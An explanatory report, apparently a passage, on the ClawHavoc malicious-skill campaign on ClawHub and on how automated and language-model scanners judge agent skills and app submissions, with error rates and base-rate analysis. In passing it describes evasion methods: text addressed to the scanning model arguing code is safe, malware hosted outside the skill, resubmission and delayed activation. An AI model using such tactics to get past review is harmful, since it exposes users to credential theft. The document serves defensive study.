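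Published totals for the attack differ widely:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Malicious skills | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 1 February | ThaiCERT | more than 230 | Skills found on ClawHub and GitHub |
| 1 February | Koi | 341 of 2,857 | Every skill on ClawHub at the time of the audit |
| 5 February | Antiy | 1,184 | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 of over 10,700 | Koi's findings as it continued scanning |

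The lowest figure comes from ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), which covers only the first few days. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the increase from 341 to 1,184 to a widening investigation. That can't be the whole explanation, because Koi's count of 824 is eleven days newer than Antiy's 1,184.

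Much of the gap probably comes from what each company counted. Koi started with the skills listed at one point in time, while Antiy searched the historical repository, which includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. Antiy may also have counted several versions of a skill separately, since ClawHub keeps every version.

Koi's audit, which found that 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, is the best source for that share because both of its numbers describe the same set of skills. By 16 February Koi's share was about 8%, so ClawHub had gained harmless skills faster than Koi found malicious ones. The 41% obtained by dividing Antiy's 1,184 malicious skills by the 2,857 skills Koi audited is meaningless, because many of the 1,184 were not among the 2,857.

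ClawHub seems to have tightened its entry rules since then, as well as adding scanners. One user's publishing guide on ClawHub describes an error message requiring a GitHub account to be at least 14 days old, and another guide there mentions a possible limit of five new skills an hour. At that rate, the account that published 354 skills on 31 January would have needed almost three days. But seven accounts publishing in parallel could have uploaded all 386 in about eleven hours, so an hourly limit mainly gives people more time to notice a mass upload.

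### Whether entry rules deter attackers

Google credits its entry rules and its AI-based checks with discouraging attackers from even trying. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports this as Google's explanation for the lower number of blocked apps in 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* gives the totals for three years:

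| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps that Google blocked from Google Play | 2.28 million | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| Developer accounts that Google banned | 333,000 | 158,000 | 80,000 |
| New malicious apps that Google found outside Google Play | 5 million | 13 million | 27 million |

Blocked apps fell by 26% in 2025, and bans by about half. The trouble is that the number of blocked apps depends on two things, how many bad apps developers submit and what share of them Google catches. Only the blocked totals in this example are real:

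| | Bad apps submitted | Share caught | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.95 million | 80% | 2.36 million | 0.59 million |
| 2025, if fewer people tried | 2.19 million | 80% | 1.75 million | 0.44 million |
| 2025, if Google caught a smaller share | 2.95 million | 59% | 1.75 million | 1.20 million |

Google would report the same 1.75 million in both versions of 2025, although one has almost three times as many misses as the other.

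Most policy violations aren't malicious, and Google's early checks now prompt developers to fix many of them before submitting, which could also have lowered the total. A developer whose app would have been blocked in 2024 for a broken privacy link might have fixed the link before submitting in 2025. The number of apps that Google stopped from getting excessive access to sensitive data fell even further, from 1.3 million to 255,000, and early warnings about permissions could well account for some of that drop.

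The drop in bans is better evidence of deterrence, because verification and testing make throwaway accounts harder to set up. Bans more than halved in 2024, the first full year of the testing rule. But Google blocked slightly more apps than in 2023, so the drop in bans doesn't show that bad apps became less common. The number of bans also depends on how readily Google bans accounts.

The growth in malicious apps outside Google Play may mean that attackers moved elsewhere. It may also reflect better detection by Google or a general increase in malware, which AI also makes easier to produce. If attackers were becoming more active everywhere, a fall in blocks on Google Play could mean either that the entry rules worked very well or that more malware was getting through.

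To tell these explanations apart, Google would need to publish the total number of submissions and an estimate of how many bad apps it misses. It could estimate this by thoroughly inspecting a random sample of newly published apps, using the same definitions and methods each year. If the number of missed apps fell along with the number of blocked apps, deterrence would be the likely explanation.

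Google could also measure the effect of its tester rule directly, because the rule applies only to personal accounts opened after 13 November 2023. It could compare personal accounts opened shortly before and shortly after that date, and count how many in each group later tried to publish malware. If the later group contained far fewer attackers, and there was no matching rise in attackers among new company accounts, which are exempt, the rule probably kept some attackers out.

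## How automated scanning reaches a verdict

A scanner usually produces findings, such as "this script reads a password file", and then applies a rule that turns them into a verdict. A store can also collect findings from several scanners and leave the verdict to a person or a language model. Either step can go wrong, since a scanner may miss that the script reads a password file, or may detect this and rate it as harmless.

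### Eight scanning techniques

| Technique | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| File hash and reputation | The exact contents of a file, and any web addresses in it | A match with something already known, or no match |
| Fixed rules | Code and text | Every passage that fits a listed pattern |
| Data-flow analysis | Code | Routes that data can take through the program |
| Sandbox run | The working program | A log of the files it opened and the connections it made |
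| Similarity matching | Code, images, names and descriptions | The most similar known products |
| Trained classifier | Measured features, such as the permissions an app requests | A probability that the submission is harmful |
| Language model | The text of the code and instructions | Findings with written reasons |
| Agent | A whole folder, and tools for searching it | Findings with evidence from several files |

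A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so a store can recognize known malware almost instantly. But changing a single character produces a completely different hash, so a slightly edited copy no longer matches. Reputation services partly compensate for this by pooling many sources. VirusTotal, which Google owns, combines about 70 antivirus engines with ratings of web addresses, but it still works best against malware that someone has seen before.

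Rule-based scanners search for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. They are fast and always give the same result for the same input. But an attacker can phrase an instruction in a way no rule covers, and harmless text can match a rule by accident. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based scanner that flagged an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as dangerous code.

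Data-flow analysis follows a piece of data through a program. Suppose a script reads a bank password on line 3, copies it under another name on line 20 and sends something to a website on line 90. Data-flow analysis connects these three steps, which a rule that checks one line at a time may miss. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* does this for Python programs and for chains of shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. It can't follow a route that exists only in written instructions to an agent. Finding a route also doesn't establish that anything is wrong. Yang and colleagues mention clawcall, a skill for making phone calls, which a scanner blocked for sending its access key to the service that had issued the key, although that is how the skill logs in.

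A store can run a program in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and record what the program does. This can reveal code that the program downloads only once it is running. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes sandbox testing as the most accurate evidence about a skill, but expensive to do for a whole store. A malicious program may also wait until the test is over, perhaps for a week, before doing harm. Skills are especially hard to test this way because their effects depend on the agent that follows them and on what the agent's owner asks for.

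Similarity matching can catch edited copies that hashes miss. For example, a scanner could group the near-identical skills in ClawHavoc and trace them to one known bad skill. But it has nothing to compare a new attack with, and it may flag legitimate products built from the same template, such as booking apps that one company makes for many clients.

A trained classifier learns from past submissions which combinations of features tended to go with harm, so nobody has to write each rule. It can fail on attacks unlike those in its training data, and it learns any mistakes in the labels. Koc and colleagues released scan results for 67,453 skills partly so that others could train such models. But a language model assigned the labels in that dataset, so a classifier trained on them would tend to repeat that model's errors.

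A language model can read instructions and code together and compare what a product claims to do with what it does, which makes it well suited to scanning skills. VirusTotal (2026) warned that many skills ask users to paste a command into a terminal or to download and run a program during setup. In those cases the malware may not be in the skill's folder, so a scanner has to understand what the skill is asking the user to do. Length limits how much the model can check. Cisco's scanner puts a skill's contents into a single prompt and leaves out whatever exceeds its size limits. An attacker can also include a passage addressed to the model that argues the code is safe.

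An agent can open one file and follow a reference in it to another. The skill-vetter tool gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a procedure for checking a skill's source, files and permissions. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the agent could read and search files but could not run code or use the web. An agent with those limits can't inspect a program that the skill will download later.

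Agents also cost more. Yang and colleagues estimated that, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Cisco's single prompt cost $0.03 per skill and AI-Infra-Guard, an agent-based scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, cost $0.55. At $0.55 each, scanning Apple's 54,000 daily submissions would cost about $30,000 a day, and phone apps are generally much larger than skills. But with a small open model, Qwen3.6, AI-Infra-Guard cost less than half a cent per skill. ClawHub's own fixed rules took a twentieth of a second and used no model.

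### ClawHub's scanners from February to November 2026

ClawHub began adding scanners within days of the ClawHavoc uploads and has changed the set several times since.

| 2026 | Scanners and other evidence | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | VirusTotal | VirusTotal's language model, Code Insight |
| Mid-February to March | VirusTotal and a review by GPT-5-mini | Unclear, as listings could show both verdicts |
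| May | Fixed rules, VirusTotal, notes from the publisher | A language-model review, though some fixed rules could block immediately |
| June | Fixed rules, VirusTotal, SkillSpector | ClawScan, using GPT-5.5 |
| July | Fixed rules, SkillSpector | ClawScan, using GPT-5.5 |
| November | Fixed rules, SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard | ClawScan |

Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, reported the first change on 9 February. As OpenClaw described it, ClawHub packed each skill into a single file and looked up the file's hash in VirusTotal's database. If the database had no analysis by Code Insight, ClawHub uploaded the whole package for one. Code Insight runs on Google's Gemini model and summarizes what a skill does from a security point of view. ClawHub approved skills that Code Insight judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads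 of malicious ones. OpenClaw told publishers that the scan ran after they published, so it is unclear whether users could install a skill before the scan finished.

A second opinion soon followed from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which rated one skill benign on 11 February, according to ClawHub's *Skill Audit by Raini* (2026). On 4 March, the same model marked another skill as suspicious, according to ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026). That skill was supposed to be a security scanner. It advertised VirusTotal checks and asked for an access key, but its code only searched for patterns on the user's computer and exempted itself from the search.

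By May, ClawHub's *Security + Moderation* described Code Insight's verdict as advisory, and new uploads stayed in review until ClawHub's own language-model check finished. A match with one of the rules for malicious code still blocked a skill at once and hid everything else by the same publisher. After the documentation changed again in June, a fixed-rule finding was no longer enough to block an installation. Over these months, the decision moved from the separate scanners to ClawScan, ClawHub's name for its combined review by a language model.

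ClawHub added SkillSpector, a scanner made by the chip company NVIDIA, to its checks in June (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks*). By late November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* also listed AI-Infra-Guard, which ClawHub calls A.I.G. ClawHub was rejecting every skill that contained compiled Python files because the current version of A.I.G couldn't inspect them. Technical notes in the same documentation name one more scanner, Endor, but don't make clear whether it runs on every submission.

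VirusTotal is no longer listed as part of a ClawHub audit. It was already missing in July from OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), which publishes the settings ClawHub is supposed to use in production. ClawHub may still run VirusTotal separately. If it has dropped the service, that would be significant because in May VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, far more than any other scanner.

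### One skill, five stages

The security company Trail of Bits made a deliberately harmful test skill called csv-summarizer. It claims to summarize a spreadsheet file but also prints every environment variable. These settings often include passwords and access keys. Suppose somebody had submitted it to ClawHub in June 2026, when all five stages were in use.

The first stage is the hash lookup. Trail of Bits has published the files, so VirusTotal might already have them on record. But the package that ClawHub hashes also contains information about the publisher and the version history, so the same skill uploaded from a different account gets a different hash. This probably helped mass uploaders, whose copies would all have looked new at this stage.

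VirusTotal's antivirus engines then scan the files inside the package. A short script that prints settings contains no known malware, so most engines would probably pass it. The fixed rules are more likely to catch it because they check for access to credentials in environment variables. They flagged such access in 1,298 of the 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues studied. Many legitimate skills also need an access key, so this finding alone is weak evidence that a skill is malicious.

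In OpenClaw's documentation for ClawScan, SkillSpector gave an example skill, csv-summarizer, a risk score of 31 out of 100 and recommended caution. It listed a high-severity finding in the script and a medium-severity one in the instructions. Cisco's scanner, which is not part of ClawHub's pipeline, found nothing in the same skill and marked it safe. Both scanners seem to have run without a language model, so this comparison doesn't test either at its best.

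In the last stage, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, receives the skill, all the scanners' results, and the skill's origin and moderation history. The agent doesn't run the skill. It mainly judges whether the skill's access and behaviour fit its stated purpose. In a snapshot from 31 May, GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts. A spreadsheet summarizer doesn't need every password on the computer, so csv-summarizer should be judged suspicious or malicious, though the documentation doesn't include its final verdict.

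ClawScan does not simply count the scanners' votes. The snapshot shows what became of the skills that each scanner flagged:

| Flagged by | Total | Clean | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 1,847 | 3,228 | 150 |
| Fixed rules | 4,434 | 1,355 | 3,053 | 26 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 13,633 | 19,209 | 14 |
| None of them | 31,853 | 26,470 | 5,333 | 50 |

ClawScan cleared more than a third of the skills that VirusTotal had flagged, and labelled 50 skills malicious that no scanner had flagged. In those cases it relied on other evidence, such as the skill's origin.

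Some of this reflects the difference between what a skill can do and whether it is malicious. The skill granola got SkillSpector's maximum score of 100 because it uses the owner's login to copy meeting notes, but it does so openly, and ClawScan marked it clean. A remote control for Roku televisions from a known OpenClaw contributor still got a suspicious verdict because it could also take commands through channels it had not properly disclosed. The malicious group also includes software that doesn't attack its user, such as browse, a skill that openly promotes getting past websites' defences against bots.

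A combined verdict lets GPT-5.5 dismiss a flag that makes no sense in context, but a mistake by the model can also override several correct scanners. Agreement between ClawScan and SkillSpector is weaker confirmation than it looks, because SkillSpector also uses a language model. Koc and colleagues warn that the two may agree for shared reasons.

### What a ClawHub verdict triggers

In the May snapshot, ClawScan rated 37.8% of ClawHub skills suspicious and 0.3% malicious. A "suspicious" rating leaves the choice to the user. Koc and colleagues explain it as advice to review a skill before trusting it, so it covers unclear descriptions and excessive permissions as well as possible attacks.

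By November, listings used finer labels. "Pass" means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk, "Review" means that the user should read the findings first, and "Warn" means that there is a more serious concern. A separate risk level shows how much power a skill would have if it worked as intended. A legitimate skill that publishes posts from its owner's account might therefore get "Review" and medium risk.

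A "malicious" verdict means users should not install the skill. ClawHub can block the version, and the publisher can download the scan results, correct the skill and upload a new version, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Severe findings can lead to a moderation hold, which may hide the publisher's existing and new skills until ClawHub reviews the problem. ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. It automatically warns any publisher who crosses its threshold, and may automatically act against the account if the signs persist past a deadline.

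An audit that hasn't finished appears as "Pending", and one that failed to complete appears as "Error". If a store treated a scanner crash as a clean result, attackers would have a reason to crash the scanner.

### From findings to a decision

Cisco's skill-scanner, SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard each turn findings into a recommendation in a different way, and they also give their language models different powers.

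In skill-scanner, one finding rated high or critical is enough to block a skill. The language model can add findings or raise the severity of existing ones, but it can't remove anything the fixed rules found. Turning it on therefore can't reduce false alarms and may add some. Cisco also offers an optional stage, the meta-analyzer, in which a model filters out likely false alarms from all sources, including the fixed rules.

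SkillSpector uses its language model both to add findings and to review them. Three model-based checks add findings, then a second pass reviews all findings, including those from fixed rules, and keeps only those it can confirm with enough confidence. According to BestHub's *How NVIDIA’s Open‑Source SkillSpector Secures AI Agent Skills Before Installation*, SkillSpector then adds 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for each high one, 10 for each medium one and 5 for each low one. It multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains scripts that can run. A final score above 20 means caution, and one above 50 means "do not install".

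AI-Infra-Guard's agent works in three stages: it gathers information about the skill, looks for harmful behaviour, and then reviews its findings to merge duplicates and drop apparent false positives. The skill's score starts at 100 and falls with each remaining finding. The tool gives no final verdict, so Yang and colleagues counted a score of 60 or less as a block in their study. One high-severity finding or two medium-severity ones lower the score that far.

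The same set of remaining findings can lead to quite different results:

| Findings | skill-scanner | SkillSpector, no scripts | SkillSpector, with scripts | AI-Infra-Guard, with a cut-off of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two medium | Pass | 20, safe | 26, caution | Block |
| One high | Block | 25, caution | 32.5, caution | Block |
| One critical | Block | 50, caution | 65, do not install | Block |

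In practice the tools would also report different findings and assign them different severity ratings. BestHub's point values may not match every version of SkillSpector. By those values, csv-summarizer's one high and one medium finding should total at least 35 points, but it scored 31.

Adding up points can penalize large skills, because more files leave more places for low findings. Eleven low findings make 55 points, enough for "do not install", even though none of them is serious. The opposite problem arises with skill-scanner, which passes a skill no matter how many medium findings it has. In the tests with a language model, the most common reason for its misses was that it found the problem but rated it too low to block the skill.

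A model that can remove findings can correct the fixed rules when they misfire, as with the phone-call skill, but it can also dismiss correct findings. In 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses, the model had recognized a threat and then dismissed it as harmless or outside its task. A store that doesn't let the model remove findings avoids this failure but keeps every false alarm from its rules.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of scanner. Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's audit results for about 85,000 skills and found that SkillSpector recommended against installing up to 45.8% of them, so enforcing that recommendation would have removed nearly half the catalogue. OpenClaw instead treats SkillSpector's findings as advice to ClawScan. In one example it gives, ClawScan judged a skill with 173 findings suspicious rather than malicious. NVIDIA recommends a stricter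 policy, under which people who release skills hold back any release with a high or critical finding until they have fixed the problem or formally accepted it. That policy would hold back csv-summarizer, which SkillSpector's score only marks for caution.

### What the other stores disclose

No other major store publishes its pipeline in comparable detail, although most of them name some of their techniques.

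Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app, but it doesn't define a check, which could be a full run in a sandbox or a test for one forbidden word. A single alarm can't be enough to reject an app unless the checks are extraordinarily accurate. If each of 10,000 independent checks wrongly flagged one harmless app in 10,000, about 63% of harmless apps would set off at least one alarm. Google must therefore combine or rank the results, but its method is not public. Whether a language model can reject an app without a person's agreement is also unknown.

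Apple describes what its AI tools are for but not how they work. The tools evidently use some form of similarity matching to find apps that resemble one another, and they must compare an update with the previous version to spot suspicious changes. Apple hasn't published thresholds or the share of submissions that its tools flag. The scanners may mainly direct the human reviewer's attention, but when a review lasts a minute, a scan that finds nothing unusual could in practice decide the outcome.

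The Chrome Web Store uses both automated and manual review, according to Google's documentation. Reviews can take longer for extensions that ask for broad access to websites or contain a lot of code or hard-to-read code. Google also forbids developers to disguise their code and requires the extension's program logic to be in the package they submit. These rules make scanning easier, because scanners would have little to inspect if an extension loaded its program from a website after installation.

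Microsoft's documentation for the VS Code Marketplace is more specific about techniques. The marketplace scans every new extension and every update with several antivirus engines, and the extension becomes public only once it passes. Microsoft also runs extensions in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, to observe their behaviour. It doesn't disclose how long each run lasts or how closely it imitates a real programmer's work, and these determine how easily malware could stay inactive until the run ends.

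Open VSX relied mainly on reports and removals until early 2026, when the Eclipse Foundation announced checks before publication. The foundation planned to look for names that imitate other extensions, passwords or keys accidentally left in the files, and known malicious patterns, and to hold suspicious uploads for review. The name check is a form of similarity matching and the pattern check is a form of fixed rule, so a new attack under an original name could pass both.

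In its published account of Steam's review, Valve doesn't say which malware scanners it uses, if any, or how their findings would affect a decision. The name SteamGPT, which apparently refers to an internal AI tool at Valve, comes from leaked material rather than Valve's developer documentation. There is no good evidence that Valve uses the tool to check submitted games.

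## How often automated verdicts are wrong

Researchers have measured scanner errors in most detail for agent skills, because the skills and the code of several scanners are public. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, including four that skill hubs use. They ran each scanner that needs a language model with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4 separately.

The abstract gives the sample as 1,147 skills, but the paper's seven datasets add up to 1,477 (886 malicious and 591 harmless), as do the results for each scanner. The lower number is probably a mistake. The ranges below cover the three models.

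| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's fixed rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security, fixed rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner, fixed rules only | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner with a language model | 4.9–11.9% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector, fixed rules only | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 5.8–31.3% | 7.0–22.2% |
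| AI-Infra-Guard | 12.5–20.2% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter | 5.4–7.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

Cisco's skill-scanner did best among the scanners that hubs use. With the Qwen3.6 model, it missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. Skill-vetter, which no hub uses, did best overall. With the same model, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones.

Language models clearly helped, but the more expensive one wasn't always better. Skill-vetter cost about 50 cents per skill with GPT-5.4 and about a tenth of a cent with Qwen3.6. With GPT-5.4, it flagged 30.8% of the harmless skills.

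The study ranks scanners by F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner catches, and precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect scanner has an F1 score of 1, and low precision or low recall reduces the score. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter had a precision of 95.7% and a recall of 93.0%, which gives an F1 of 0.943. But a bad scanner can still score well when most of the test skills are malicious. A program that flagged all 1,477 skills would score 0.75, just below skillscan-security's 0.77.

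### The same scanner in other tests

On MalWild, a dataset of 95 malicious and 34 harmless skills from public registries, changing only the language model raised AI-Infra-Guard's F1 from 0.16 to 0.79. The scanner caught 9 of the 95 malicious skills with DeepSeek-V4 and 69 with Qwen3.6. DeepSeek-V4 did better overall, with an F1 of 0.86 across all seven datasets. MalWild is unusually hard because the 34 harmless skills were all originally labelled malicious, so the two groups look alike. Flagging every skill in MalWild would give an F1 of 0.85, which is higher than AI-Infra-Guard's score with any of the models.

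A scanner can also give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times with Qwen3.6, and the verdict changed on 64% of the MalWild skills for AI-Infra-Guard, 57% for SkillSpector, 33% for skill-vetter and 16% for skill-scanner. The F1 scores mostly stayed stable because new errors replaced old ones.

An attacker can exploit inconsistent verdicts by resubmitting. If a scanner has a 20% chance of passing a malicious skill each time, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five attempts gets through. A store could keep the worst verdict for identical files, but an attacker can get around this by changing the files slightly.

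New kinds of attack are a bigger problem. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed 7.0% of malicious skills in the main comparison, but about 109 of 154, or 71%, on SkillSafetyBench, a dataset outside that comparison.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested twelve scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They generated most of the malicious skills with a language model and kept only those whose attack worked when an agent ran them in a sandbox. Five of the results show how widely scanners differ:

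| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 71.3% | 2.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 13.4% | 15.5% |
| skill-scanner with a language model | 7.3% | 36.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner with a language model | 1.6% | 23.4% |

In this study, skill-scanner flagged twice the share of harmless skills that it flagged in the other study, which used a different model and different harmless skills. VirusTotal's recall was 66 percentage points higher on the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues had collected from public sources, which moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Two accounts had published 81% of those skills, and a scanner that recognizes one big campaign does very well on such a narrow sample.

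Scanners also tend to do worse when the attack is in the instructions rather than the code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports that simpler scanners missed up to 89% of skills whose threat came from instructions or from several parts working together.

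Vendors' own figures can look much better. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, reported that the security company Snyk's critical-level checks caught 90–100% of malicious skills with no false alarms. However, they measured recall on 76 malicious skills that they had found by checking the scanner's own flags, so the set could not include any skill the scanner missed. They measured false alarms on the 100 most popular skills of one hub. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of producing none, and popular skills are probably easier to clear than obscure ones. MalSkillBench may also have tested a different version of Snyk's scanner.

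### Why scanners make these errors

Yang and colleagues manually sorted 2,790 findings that had led to false alarms. Access to passwords, settings or other local data accounted for 36% of them, and nearly half of that group were normal exchanges with a service, such as logging in. Another 19% concerned supposedly exploitable code, but in over half of these cases the code only handled local inputs.

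Some of the other false alarms came from scanners flagging ordinary text. One skill told the agent not to ask the user for permission before starting phase 3 of a task, and a scanner flagged this as an attempt to bypass permission checks. SkillSpector flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a common programming tool, because someone might one day compromise the site it downloads from.

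Scanners with fixed rules mostly missed attacks because they didn't detect them. Scanners with a language model detected the attack but didn't block it in 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner. In 92 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across the three models, the agent detected the malicious instructions but let the skill through because its folder contained no code to carry them out. This exception is dangerous because the ClawHavoc skills also kept their malware elsewhere and told users to install it. In 39 misses by skill-scanner, the model never received the instructions because they exceeded its size limit.

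Stricter rules can catch more attacks, but they can also reject more harmless skills. In skillscan-security, the rule for undeclared network access fired on 48% of malicious skills and 29% of harmless ones. If that finding alone were enough to block a skill, the scanner would reject all of those harmless skills.

Better instructions to the model can reduce both false alarms and misses. Yang and colleagues instructed skill-vetter not to dismiss an attack just because the code was missing or the harm came later, and to accept sensitive operations that serve the skill's purpose. They tested the change with three models on three datasets, using skills they had not studied before. F1 rose in eight of the nine model-dataset combinations, by up to 0.23. With GPT-5.4 on 300 skills from MalSkillBench, false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 and misses from 11 to 6.

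SkillSafetyBench is the fairest test of the new instructions, because the researchers hadn't used it when they analyzed the errors. On this benchmark, the improved scanner still missed 21% to 74% of malicious skills, depending on the model. With Qwen3.6, it missed slightly more than before.

### When scanners disagree

ClawHub's scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues studied 67,453 skills in their June 2026 paper, and VirusTotal, the fixed rules or SkillSpector flagged 35,600 of them. Of those flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one of the three. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of all those studied.

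SkillSpector accounts for most of the 81.9%. It flagged almost half of all skills, and no other scanner flagged 26,527 of those. A scanner that flags so many skills can have only a small overlap with one that flags far fewer. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged, the two would have agreed on only 16% of the skills flagged by either, and they actually agreed on 9.4%.

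VirusTotal and the fixed rules are a better comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one of them, 6.5% were flagged by both, though the overlap could have been as high as 85%. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was below 0.1 for every pair.

None of these numbers is an error rate, because two scanners can disagree and both be right. VirusTotal may pass a skill because its files contain no known malware, while SkillSpector flags it because the skill can read all of its owner's email. Two scanners can also agree on a wrong verdict, for example if neither detects an attack hidden in the skill's instructions.

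VirusTotal and SkillSpector disagreed on 46.7% of skills. If both had given yes-or-no verdicts on the same question, one of them would have been wrong each time they disagreed, so their error rates would have added up to at least 46.7%. Even then, the disagreement rate wouldn't show how much of that total came from each scanner.

Scanners on another hub, Skills.sh, disagree similarly. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the hub. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 72% of those were flagged by only one scanner, and just 33 skills were flagged by all five.

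### Who decides what is malicious

To count errors, researchers need correct answers to compare the verdicts with. Koc and colleagues call the labels in their dataset a silver standard because GPT-5.5, rather than human experts, produced nearly all of them. They planned to add human labels later.

A language model's verdicts are weak ground truth for testing scanners because a scanner that makes the same mistakes as the model will look accurate. Suppose GPT-5.5 mistakes an attack for a routine setup step and labels the skill clean. The test will then mark a scanner built on a similar model correct when it passes the skill, and count a false alarm against a better scanner that catches the attack.

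On ClawHub, GPT-5.5 also received the other scanners' results, so its verdicts are not independent of theirs. A different model or policy could also change which skills are labeled "clean" and which "suspicious", the two classes that contain 99.7% of the skills.

Human experts also disagree. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the original MalWild dataset from 157 skills that had misbehaved in a sandbox and that two researchers had confirmed as malicious. The registries later removed all 157. Yang and colleagues confirmed only 95 of them as malicious, judged 34 harmless, and put the other 28 in between. They required clear intent to harm the user, which is hard to determine from a skill's files.

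Taking a majority vote among scanners doesn't reliably show how often each one is wrong. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, a 2018 paper on antivirus engines, estimated that Kaspersky's engine wrongly flagged 18.6% of the harmless files in the paper's data. The rate looked substantially lower when measured by majority vote.

More context can also change a verdict. In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues looked at skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 classifier had flagged. Behaviour that looks odd in a skill may make sense in the larger project, so they used a language model to compare 2,887 of these skills with the rest of the GitHub project each came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

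Most of the other 99.48% were probably false alarms, because malicious skills are rare, but the study doesn't show that all of them were. The model read only short extracts from each project. The 15 were all in projects that looked suspicious themselves, so a malicious skill in an innocent-looking project wouldn't have counted. The study also left out ClawHub's skills, which had no GitHub project to compare, although the largest known attack took place there. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged them all harmless, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting 10% of projects.

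### Why most flags can be false alarms

The base rate is the share of submissions that are harmful. In the main test by Yang and colleagues, it was 60%, far higher than in any real store. Precision falls when the base rate falls, even if the scanner is just as good.

Suppose a store receives 100,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter catches 930 of the 1,000 malicious skills. It also flags 6,237 (6.3%) of the 99,000 harmless ones, so 13% of the 7,167 skills it flags are malicious.

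A base rate of 0.16% comes from Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. One of 12% matches Koi's audit of ClawHub during ClawHavoc. The table uses the error rates measured with Qwen3.6:

| Base rate | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | skill-scanner | 11,412 | 15,664 | 42% |
| 12% | skill-vetter | 11,160 | 5,544 | 67% |
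| 1% | skill-scanner | 951 | 17,622 | 5.1% |
| 1% | skill-vetter | 930 | 6,237 | 13% |
| 0.16% | skill-scanner | 152 | 17,772 | 0.8% |
| 0.16% | skill-vetter | 149 | 6,290 | 2.3% |

At the lowest base rate, one in every 43 skills that skill-vetter flags would be malicious. The scanner flags one in 16 harmless skills. For half its flags to be correct, it could flag only about one in 670 harmless skills.

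In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about detecting network intrusions, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that security researchers still underestimate the problem. People tend to look at a low false-alarm rate and forget how many harmless cases it applies to. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than its makers expected. They still preferred false alarms to misses because human analysts could sort through the alarms. That requires enough analysts, and stores are short of reviewers.

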